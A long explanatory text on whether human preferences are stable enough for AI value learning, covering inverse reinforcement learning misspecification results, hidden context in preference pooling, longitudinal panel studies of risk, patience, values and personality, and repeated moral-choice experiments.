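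Inferring values from behaviour requires a model of how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the standard models are harmless. If the goal is only to find the best course of action, the noisy-choice formula gives the right answer whenever the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, however they divide the rest of their choices. For ranking every possible course of action correctly, the only harmless error is a wrong beta. A model in which people always choose perfectly tolerates no error.

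The condition about the most frequent action fails after a lasting change. In the switched office, everyone ordered soup for 80 days and sandwiches from then on. If an engineer pools all the orders, soup leads until day 160, when the two are tied. Between the switch and day 160, the pooled fit gets even the best action wrong, and on day 160 it ranks the two equally. In general, after a complete change of taste, the new favourite takes as long to draw level in the pooled data as the old taste had lasted.

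In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate asked how large the errors can be. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every course of action the same way. They proved that a small error in behaviour guarantees a small error in the inferred reward only if very different reward functions always produce noticeably different behaviour. The noisy-choice formula doesn't meet this condition, and neither does any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward.

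Someone who looks almost indifferent shows why. In the 50/50 version of Ana's case, the fitted difference is 0.03 in favour of soup if soup situations happen to make up 51 per cent of the sample, and 0.03 in favour of the sandwich if they make up 49 per cent. Her rate of soup orders differs by less than two percentage points between the two samples, but the ranking reverses, which is the largest distance on the scale. The measure ignores how much is at stake, so it exaggerates the harm for a person who really is nearly indifferent, since the reversal would do them almost no harm. Ana only looks indifferent, and she has 2 units at stake every day.

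A second result concerns the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If the engineer's value for it is even slightly wrong, the error is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on the scale. For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it the next day. For a person with a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel exactly, so they don't affect behaviour and no observer can detect them. For a person with a factor of 0.91, entering the café has a net reward of −10. Larger rewards and penalties would leave a larger remainder, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. The same problem arises if the engineer is slightly wrong about the consequences of actions.

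These results concern guarantees and don't show that large errors are common. An engineer could rule out many strange reward functions in advance, including the café payments, as long as the person's true reward function is still allowed.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They also began with a negative result, that a tiny error in the model of the chooser can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their proof alters the chooser's probabilities at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which a real person is unlikely to do. They then found a condition under which small errors stay small:

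$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's probabilities $\tilde\pi$, and is zero when they agree. The condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each choice probability to curve downwards by at least $c$ as the reward parameters vary. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla.

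The bound on the reward error depends heavily on $c$. In a Bradley-Terry model with two options and preferences of up to 2 units, $c$ is about 0.105, so the squared error in reward is at most 19 times the error in the model. If preferences can be as strong as 5 units, the multiplier is about 300. At that strength people choose their favourite more than 99 per cent of the time, so even a large increase in strength hardly changes their choices.

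The two groups' results on the discount factor differ because they rest on different assumptions, and both are correct. Hong and colleagues derive a bound that shrinks steadily as the engineer's discount factor approaches the true one. They assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which excludes undetectable payments like those at the café. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can have nearly the same parameters and still rank everything in opposite orders. The bound can be loose. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of about 4.4, whereas the divergence between a 73 per cent and an 88 per cent chance of soup is less than 0.1.

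The experiments are therefore important evidence for the optimistic view. Hong and colleagues simulated choosers in small grid worlds who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control, and players of a spacecraft-landing game who misjudged the controls or were still learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the chooser. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and combined their play into a single imitation of human behaviour. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the model came closer to this imitation.

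This is encouraging about errors of skill. But the unknown reward in the landing game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and every player had the same goal throughout. The theorems on both sides also assume that one true reward function exists. If a person's preferences changed halfway through the data, there is no single true reward function for the inferred one to approximate.

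### Hidden context and the Borda count

Ana's unrecorded situations are an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week, the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following. They proved that when the standard method pools comparisons across hidden contexts, it ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others.

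The proof starts from the condition that the best-fitting scores must satisfy. Let $u(a)$ be the fitted score of option $a$, let $\sigma$ be the Bradley-Terry function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, and let $p(a,c)$ be the actual share of comparisons in which people prefer $a$ to $c$. If every pair appears equally often, training stops when, for each option,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(u(a) - u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

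The left side is the model's predicted total number of wins for option $a$, and the right side is the actual number. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so the option that wins more often must have the higher score. The ranking therefore depends only on the number of wins, not on how much anyone cared about them.

A minority can lose badly as a result. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from customers, most of whom come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Suppose there are three kinds of content, 80 per cent of customers have high incomes, and everyone always picks the content that is worth more to them:

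| Content | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 2.6 |
| Campus life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

The Pell Grant has the highest average value and the lowest score. If it were worth 2,000 to the low-income students, their choices and the scores would be the same. The same arithmetic applies if the two groups are one person's ordinary days and the one day in five when something matters to them enormously.

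Siththaranjan and colleagues give another example, in which the ranking is wrong even though the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Option $a$ has a value of 10 for 60 per cent of people and 0 for the rest. Option $b$ has a value of 3 for 90 per cent and 1 for the rest, and option $c$ has a value of 2 for everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. Option $a$ beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. Option $b$ beats $a$ 40 per cent of the time and $c$ 90 per cent of the time, so it wins 65 per cent of its comparisons overall and comes first. Without $c$, option $a$ would have come first. The ranking of two answers can thus depend on which other answers the developers include.

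No method of analysing the comparisons can fully solve this problem. Suppose option $b$ is worth 3 more than option $a$ to half the population and 1 less to the other half, so $b$ is better by 1 on average. In a second population, $b$ is worth 1 more than $a$ to half and 3 less to the other half, so it is worse by 1 on average. Both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about at least one.

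Pooling still produces a fitted ranking that matches the ranking by average value if the hidden influences raise or lower each option's value independently and follow the same distribution for every option. Lapses such as the erratic office's slips on the order form roughly meet this condition. Income does not, because it changes the value of the Pell Grant but not that of the other two options. Fridays and lasting changes also tend to affect particular options.

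Average value isn't always the right standard either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count offers some protection against that, but it also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, since ranking a strong rival last can help their favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of values for each option, one of several methods that represent the variation instead of averaging it.

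### People who are still learning what they like

Sometimes people seem to change their preferences when they are only discovering them. A person who samples many kinds of film before settling on thrillers may have been bound to like thrillers best from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analysed what an observer can infer from such a person. In its model, the learner repeatedly chooses an action and experiences its reward, but the observer sees only the actions. The true reward function $R^*$ stays fixed, and only the learner's knowledge of it changes.

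They first consider a *no-regret* learner. Regret is the total reward that the learner has missed by not taking the best action every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \le f(T)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best action, $a_t$ is the action taken at step $t$, and $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if a viewer's regret is bounded by $\sqrt{T}$, their total regret is at most 10 over 100 films and at most 100 over 10,000.

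An observer can do almost as well as this learner by predicting that the best action is whatever the learner did last. The observer then repeats the learner's mistakes one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess adds at most 1 to the observer's loss, so the total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. When there are several situations, the observer remembers the last action in each one, and the bound becomes the number of situations plus $f(T)$. An assistant could therefore make good recommendations on average without knowing when the person had finished learning.

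The observer could not learn the whole reward function this way. A diner who orders soup every day has no regret whether soup is the only dish they like or they like every dish equally. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the observer's estimate must be far from at least one of the two reward functions. With two dishes, these might be $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. For one of them, the observer's total error after 100 days will be at least 35, and it will keep growing in proportion to time. If the soup runs out, the observer cannot tell whether the diner would like another dish.

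An observer can learn more from people who keep making imperfect choices, because occasional choices of worse options show how much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who follows the noisy-choice formula with a known beta, using an estimate of each reward that gradually approaches its true value. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and works backwards through the formula, just as Ana's twenty orders gave scores for soup, sandwiches and curry. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of time, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error per step falls towards zero. This guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it weakens the less often the learner chooses some option. If someone orders curry once in a hundred lunches, the bound on the observer's error is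 about ten times looser than if they order it once in ten.

This method pools all the learner's choices over time, including early experiments. It works because those experiments become a shrinking share of the record. Thirty films watched while exploring are a tenth of the first 300 but a hundredth of the first 3,000.

A change in the preference itself is different, even when it produces the same record. Two viewers might each watch 150 comedies and then only thrillers. The first would have enjoyed thrillers more from the beginning but took a long time to find out, so choosing comedies was a mistake. The second enjoyed comedies more until their taste changed, so those choices were correct at the time but are now out of date. An assistant that knew all this should have offered the first viewer thrillers from the start and the second viewer comedies for the first 150 films.

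Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an observer cannot distinguish the two viewers by their choices alone. Other evidence can make one account more plausible. For example, someone who had already seen a hundred thrillers had little left to discover about them, while someone who switched the week after seeing a first thriller probably learned something. The question is harder if the assistant's recommendations helped produce the new taste.

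A learner who has found their favourite has no reason to switch unless something new appears, so the pooled estimate keeps improving. But if a viewer's taste has changed once, it may change again, and a longer pooled record may then be no better than a short one.

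## Surveys that question the same people over years

An old record of someone's choices is less useful if people's preferences change often. The most direct evidence of how often they change comes from panels, surveys that ask the same people the same questions again after months or years. Researchers usually summarise a panel by its retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same measure on two occasions. People can all change a great deal without lowering this correlation, so a high value does not show that their preferences stayed fixed.

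### Three senses of stability

Suppose Ana and three colleagues rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and again five years later. The table shows their first answers and three possible sets of later ones.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | |
| Later, if everyone grows bolder | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
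| Later, if they trade places | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Later, if only Dev changes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −0.2 |

If everyone grows bolder, the four can keep the same rank order even though the average rises and every answer changes. If they swap positions so that the order reverses, the average stays the same. If only Dev changes, the other three give the same answers as before, but his change is large enough to lower the average and eliminate the correlation between earlier and later answers. When nobody's answer changes, the order and the average can't change either, but a stable order or average doesn't guarantee that any individual's answer stayed the same.

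The fixed-preference assumption is about individuals, and it can be false for everyone even when the retest correlation is 1, because everyone's score could rise by the same amount. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, points out that psychologists call a trait stable when people keep their ranks, even if their levels change. These changes can be large. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports a six-year study of medical students. Their agreeableness scores had a retest correlation of 0.50 and rose by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average final-year student was more agreeable than about three quarters of the same students had been in their first year.

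### Risk, patience and trust

Economists and psychologists have studied attitudes to risk more than most preferences. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data from 33 panels, covering 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference, in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. For some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. For others, they report how often they do risky things, such as how many times they drank alcohol last week. A few are behavioural tasks, in which people choose between lotteries or pump up a simulated balloon.

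Bagaïni and colleagues estimated each kind of measure's reliability, the share of the variation between people's answers that isn't random error. Reliability is also the highest correlation to expect between test and retest when they are very close together, and the correlation falls as the time between them grows. Reliability was 0.61 for stated willingness (95 per cent interval 0.52 to 0.70), 0.60 for reported frequency (0.42 to 0.78) and only 0.25 for behavioural tasks (0.17 to 0.34).

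Reliability varies widely around these averages. It was 0.91 for reports of smoking and 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Addiction may explain some of the consistency in smoking, and Bagaïni and colleagues mention it as one reason why frequency measures reflect more than an appetite for risk. Not all tasks have low reliability. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task* pooled 220 studies and put the task's retest reliability at 0.54.

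Self-reports about risk are more consistent over time than choices in experimental tasks. One explanation is that people can draw on years of memories when they answer a general question about risk, whereas a task records only a few choices made in one session. The task also puts everyone in the same unfamiliar, tightly structured situation, where skill with numbers may affect choices as much as caution does.

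A second finding, that different measures of risk preference hardly agree with one another, is a bigger problem for value learning. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. Differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in these correlations, so random error is not the main reason. A system that inferred how cautious a person is from their lottery choices could predict very little about how they drive, however many choices it observed.

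A group's average patience can stay steady while its members' choices change. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* (2015), gave visitors to a free tax-preparation centre in Boston three lists with a total of 22 choices between 50 dollars later and a smaller sum sooner. A raffle gave one visitor in ten the payment from one of their choices. The group's choices hardly changed between 2007 and 2008. In both years, for instance, about 55 per cent preferred 35 dollars at once to 50 dollars in a month. But among the 203 people with comparable choices in both years, only 73 per cent of choices were the same, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. Only 29 per cent of the 203 switched from the sooner payment to the later one at the same point in both years on all three lists.

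*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects correlations from earlier experiments that tested the same people more than once. In studies with at least 100 people, the correlations ran from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Only one study of social preferences, such as generosity and trust, was that large. It followed 196 Vietnamese people for six years and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.28. Chuang and Schechter suspect that the published figures are too high, because researchers who find no correlation are less likely to write up the result and journals are less likely to accept it.

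In a panel study in rural Paraguay that ran from 2002 to 2010, villagers' answers about how many of their neighbours they trusted were quite stable over the years, but the correlation between their choices in risk experiments in different years was close to zero. Many villagers had probably misunderstood the choices. Interviewers offered them either 50,000 guaraníes for certain or an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000. The gamble can't pay less than the certain sum, yet 19 per cent turned it down in 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009, even after a second explanation. If an equal number chose the gamble without understanding it, 38 per cent misunderstood the question in 2007 and 54 per cent in 2009. The median villager had five years of schooling, so the result may not apply to the more educated people in most other studies.

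Schildberg-Hörisch concludes that risk preferences are moderately stable, rather than perfectly constant as economists assume. She proposes treating each person's risk preference as a distribution whose mean changes somewhat over the years, with systematic variation around that mean caused by factors such as emotion and stress.

### Values and personality

Broad values are steadier than choices in experiments. Psychologists measure these values by asking people how important they consider ten or more basic goals, such as security, achievement and helping others. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016), Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed 3,962 adults aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their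 priorities highly stable. The stability of women's conservation values (tradition, conformity and security), however, peaked at age 50 and then declined.

Personality traits are not preferences, but they affect what people want, and panels have tracked them for longer. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) analysed 152 studies and found that retest correlations kept rising until people were in their fifties. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) looked at newer studies of 178,503 people and found little further rise after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2021) found that these correlations fall in old age, largely because of changes in health. A panel that loses its sickest members will miss this decline. *Sixteen going on sixty-six*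 (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' answers in high school with their answers 50 years later.

| Measure | People | Interval | Retest correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between sooner and later payments | 203 visitors to a tax centre | 1 year | 0.46 | Meier and Sprenger |
| Discount factor calculated from those choices | The same 203 | 1 year | 0.25 | Meier and Sprenger |
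| Ten basic values, average | 270 young adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 | Vecchione and colleagues |
| Personality traits at about age 30 | Pooled studies | 6.7 years | 0.64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Personality traits at ages 50 to 70 | Pooled studies | 6.7 years | 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Personality traits from adolescence | 1,795 Americans | 50 years | 0.23 | Damian and colleagues |

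Young adults' values are steadier than their sense of identity. *Identity development and the transition to adulthood under polycrisis* (2026) measured how far young people had explored and committed to an identity, and found stability coefficients of only 0.41 to 0.49 over about a year.

Small yearly changes can also add up to a large one. After correcting for measurement error, Damian and colleagues estimated the 50-year correlation at 0.31. At a steady rate, that would be a decline of only 2.3 per cent a year. A one-year panel would then show a correlation of almost 0.98, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that people don't change. The real rate is probably uneven, with most of the change early in life, so a lifelong assistant would have most trouble with users who started young.

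### Correcting for measurement error

Survey answers contain lapses too, for instance when someone misreads a question. Suppose each answer equals the person's real level plus a random error, and the errors on the two occasions are independent. The errors spread the answers out without making the two occasions any more alike, so they pull the retest correlation towards zero. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities on the two occasions, the correlation between the real levels is

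$$r_{\text{underlying}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the measure's reliability is 0.6 on both occasions, the underlying correlation is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83. The preference is very stable, but the poor measure makes it look only moderately stable.

For behavioural tasks the correction is drastic. If a task has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfectly fixed preference will show a retest correlation of only 0.25. Low correlations on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Repetition helps, because independent errors tend to cancel. The average of $k$ equally good measurements has a reliability of

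$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

so the average of ten such tasks would reach about 0.77. An assistant that records hundreds of Ana's lunches is in a much better position than a researcher who sees her twice.

The correction depends on knowing the reliability, which is hard to estimate. If Ana really felt bolder on the day of the survey because she had just had a pay rise, the usual methods count that feeling as error. The 0.83 then describes only the lasting part of her preference, and an assistant serving her that day may also need the temporary part. If people misread a question the same way both times, the repeated error makes the retest correlation too high. The correction also applies to the group, so it doesn't show which person's answer was wrong.

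Pooling people can also make their choices look more random than they are. Meier and Sprenger suggest that this happened when they estimated randomness as if everybody were equally patient, because 23 per cent of participants never chose a later payment and 16 per cent never chose a sooner one. Individuals' choices were more consistent from year to year than the estimate predicted.

### Absent opinions or noisy answers

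Political scientists have argued for sixty years about what unstable answers mean. In 1964 Philip Converse examined a panel that had asked Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides from one survey to the next, yet answers given four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers given two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower. Converse concluded that, on an obscure question such as the government's role in housing and electric power, a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random, giving what political scientists call "non-attitudes".

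Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder replied in 2008 that much of the instability came from poor measurement. They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as economic policy. The averages were far more stable than the individual answers, as expected from the formula for repeated measurements. Under that formula, averaging ten questions with a reliability of 0.4 each would give a reliability of about 0.87.

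It is very hard to tell the two readings apart using the answers to one question. Suppose a yes-no question divides people evenly and its answers have a correlation of 0.5 between any two surveys, however far apart. Half the respondents could have a fixed opinion while the other half toss a coin each time, or everyone could have a fixed opinion and report it correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Both accounts predict that 62.5 per cent of people will give the same answer in all of three surveys. Over four surveys the predictions differ slightly, with 56 per cent never changing their answer under the first account and 53 per cent under the second.

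Averaging answers to many questions doesn't show whether people hold stable views on each issue either, because the average measures a general leaning. Someone can consistently favour a smaller state and still have no view about who should own power stations. The average would measure that leaning well, but Converse would still be right that the person has no real opinion on power stations. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) also reports evidence that falls between the two positions. Answers to some questions looked random, but people answered consistently on a number of low-profile policies as well as prominent ones.

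For value learning, the difference between misreporting an opinion and having none matters most when a system has to act on one specific question. If a person has an opinion but reports it badly, asking again will help. If they have none, more answers will only show more precisely that they are divided, and the system would do better to rely on their broader leanings or leave the decision open. The same problem affects the people who rate AI outputs.

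### Whether changes last

When someone's answer changes, it matters whether the change persists. Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts. In the *active updating* model, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change carries forward until something else happens. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a settled level and returns to it after any temporary departure. Three surveys are enough to compare them, using the equation

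$$\mathbb{E}(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\phi\, y_2 + (1-\phi)\, y_1\big]$$

Here $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's answers in order, and $\phi$ is the weight on $y_2$ when predicting $y_3$. If changes last, the second answer contains all the useful information and $\phi$ is close to 1. If people return to a settled level, both earlier answers are equally good evidence and $\phi$ is close to 0.5. Suppose Ana rates a statement 2 in one survey and 6 in the next. Ignoring the adjustments $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the best guess for her third answer is 6 if changes last and 4 if she returns to a settled level.

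Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same people three times, about two years apart. About 40 per cent of the questions showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a method that fits all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They counted each question in each panel as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions explained the answers better in 71 per cent of cases, active updating explained them better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

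Evidence that people return to a settled level is the best support that surveys offer for the fixed-preference assumption. If people do return to one, an engineer should weight old and new answers equally, as the standard fitting procedure does. A surprising answer is then more likely to reflect a lapse or an exceptional situation than a lasting change.

The exceptions concern what people do. Only the answers about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to bars favoured active updating in all three panels. Signs of lasting change appeared in 41 per cent of cases about social behaviour and 50 per cent of those about religious behaviour, such as going to church. By contrast, about 90 per cent of the cases on gender and social trust favoured settled dispositions. A system that infers values from behaviour therefore relies on evidence in which lasting changes are more common. Some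 of this persistence comes from objects and routines. A gun, for example, stays in the house until the owner gets rid of it, so the owner's wants may have changed less than the record suggests.

Neither method can be used to count how many people changed permanently. Vaisey and Kiley suspect that the number is often very small even where active updating fits better. Where settled dispositions fit better, a few people may still have changed permanently without affecting the result. The claim is therefore only that attitudes tend to be settled. Each panel also covered only about four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, notes that longer panels have found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions. Kiley and Vaisey also found that lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people.

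### Whether people expect to change

In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people underestimate how much their preferences will change, an error they called the *end-of-history illusion*. Across several studies with more than 19,000 participants, they asked some people how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In one study, participants would pay an average of 129 dollars to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only 80 dollars to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now. A designer who asks people how much their preferences are likely to change may therefore get estimates that are too low.

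Critics object that most of the comparisons involved different people, and that memory may exaggerate past change. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the personality results against a panel that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and found that actual change was closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted. But random error makes two measurements ten years apart differ even for someone who hasn't changed, while someone who answers a questionnaire for today and then for a future self in one sitting can easily keep the answers consistent.

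People's predictions can also understate how much they will change for a statistical reason, without any illusion. Suppose Ana thinks she is equally likely to become 2 points bolder or 2 points more cautious. Her best single guess about her future score is her present score, so she predicts no change, even though she expects to change by 2 points. Across many people like her, the average predicted change would be zero, while the average actual change, in either direction, would be 2 points. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, but they were hypothetical.

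In a newer study that does not rely on memory, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They then estimated the actual changes from eight panels with 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans thought extraversion changed least, but in the panels it fell by 0.78 standard deviations, the sixth largest net change among 32 characteristics.

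The contrast depends partly on how one measures change. Wright and colleagues also added up every rise and fall from year to year, and on that measure extraversion ranked only 25th of 32. Their participants were judging people in general, so the study does not show that anyone misjudges their own future. Still, the conscientiousness result is hard to dismiss, because participants rated this characteristic well below average for change, yet it was among the five that changed most in total. Someone's assurance that they will always be the same is modest evidence at best.

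### Reasons and untried situations

Even a long and accurate panel rarely shows why a person changed. Meier and Sprenger had tax records, but changes in income, employment and family size did not predict whose patience would shift. Chuang and Schechter found that illness, theft and changes in income explained little of the change in Paraguay. Their review of research on natural disasters found that people became more averse to risk in some studies and less averse in others, while one study found no effect. Some of these contradictions may be noise, but if the cause of a change is unknown, an AI system has little basis for predicting whether the change will reverse.

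A panel also covers only the situations its questions describe. Chuang and Schechter report a conversation with a man who had played a trust game in 2002. He gave all his money to an anonymous partner, who kept everything. When the researchers returned in 2007, he told one of them that he remembered how badly it had gone and had learned his lesson. His choices alone would have shown only that he had become less generous. His explanation shows why, but not whether he would now refuse to lend money to a neighbour he had known all his life.

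## Experiments that repeat or reframe the same choice

A person's circumstances can change in the years between waves of a panel study. Experimenters can repeat an identical choice within days or minutes, when little has changed. They can also ask about one preference in two ways, for instance by having people choose between two things and then put a price on each. If a single fixed reward function produces the answers, a person's answers to a repeated question should differ only because of lapses, and the way of asking should not reverse the ranking.

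### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers shuffled the patients and features each time to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion.

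Each participant's stability score was the share of presentations on which they chose the patient they favoured more often. The lowest possible score is 50 per cent, but someone who tossed a coin at all 20 presentations would average about 59 per cent, because one side usually comes up a little more often.

In the second study, stability was between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent on the uncontroversial pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent on the controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people analysed were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The first study, which had 19 participants and used simpler patient profiles, found stability between 90 and 95 per cent on its harder pairs. A person with a stability of 86 per cent, asked the same question twice, gives different answers about a quarter of the time.

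One controversial pair split the participants' answers 53 to 47, but stability on that pair was 86 per cent, so most participants clearly leaned one way. They mostly disagreed with each other, though some also answered inconsistently. Pooling their answers could make them look indifferent.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. For the same pair, answers that differed from a person's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. In the second study, a confirmation window also appeared after each choice, and participants went back less than 2 per cent of the time, which means few of the changes were accidental.

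Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's choices and found that stability fell as the two patients' scores came closer together, as the noisy-choice formula predicts. With beta set to 1, a stability of 99 per cent corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 and a stability of 86 per cent to a difference of 1.8. Unstable answers to hard questions are therefore compatible with a fixed preference. They are still a practical problem, because close calls give the most precise information about how someone weighs one feature against another, and because the outcome matters to the patients even when the chooser is almost indifferent between them.

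Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people changed the rule behind their answers. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with about 89 per cent for a simulated chooser who always followed one strict rule. They took the gap as evidence that people change their decision rules between sessions. But the simulated chooser never made a mistake, and random mistakes alone would make two models of a real person disagree more. A fairer comparison would be with a simulated chooser who follows one rule but makes as many mistakes as people do.

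Models of different people agreed on about 74 per cent of pairs, which seems to suggest that people agree with themselves barely more than with strangers. The comparison is uneven, though, because each whole-person model drew on at least five times as many answers as a single-session model and so contained less error.

Of the 82 people recruited for the second study, 29 answered every question, and the analysis includes the 52 who answered at least half. Despite the dropouts, the average stability on a controversial pair is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. A greater concern is that people who complete hundreds of these choices are probably more careful than those who drop out. If so, the figures overstate stability.

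A larger follow-up gives some evidence of real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Agreement between models of the same person was also slightly lower the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). By Converse's reasoning about panels, constant random error would not produce that decline.

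Keswani and colleagues also found that many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and their choices would look the same in both cases. An AI system should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

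In the kidney studies, one patient always received the kidney, and participants chose which one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used dilemmas in which a person can either do something that saves five people but causes one death, or do nothing. They gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and changed only the characters' names. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not".

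On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed and 14 per cent (8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma) crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those who crossed moved 3.6 points on average, so most of these reversals were not small shifts around the midpoint. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments. The artificial scenarios probably do not explain this instability, since Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about equally unstable.

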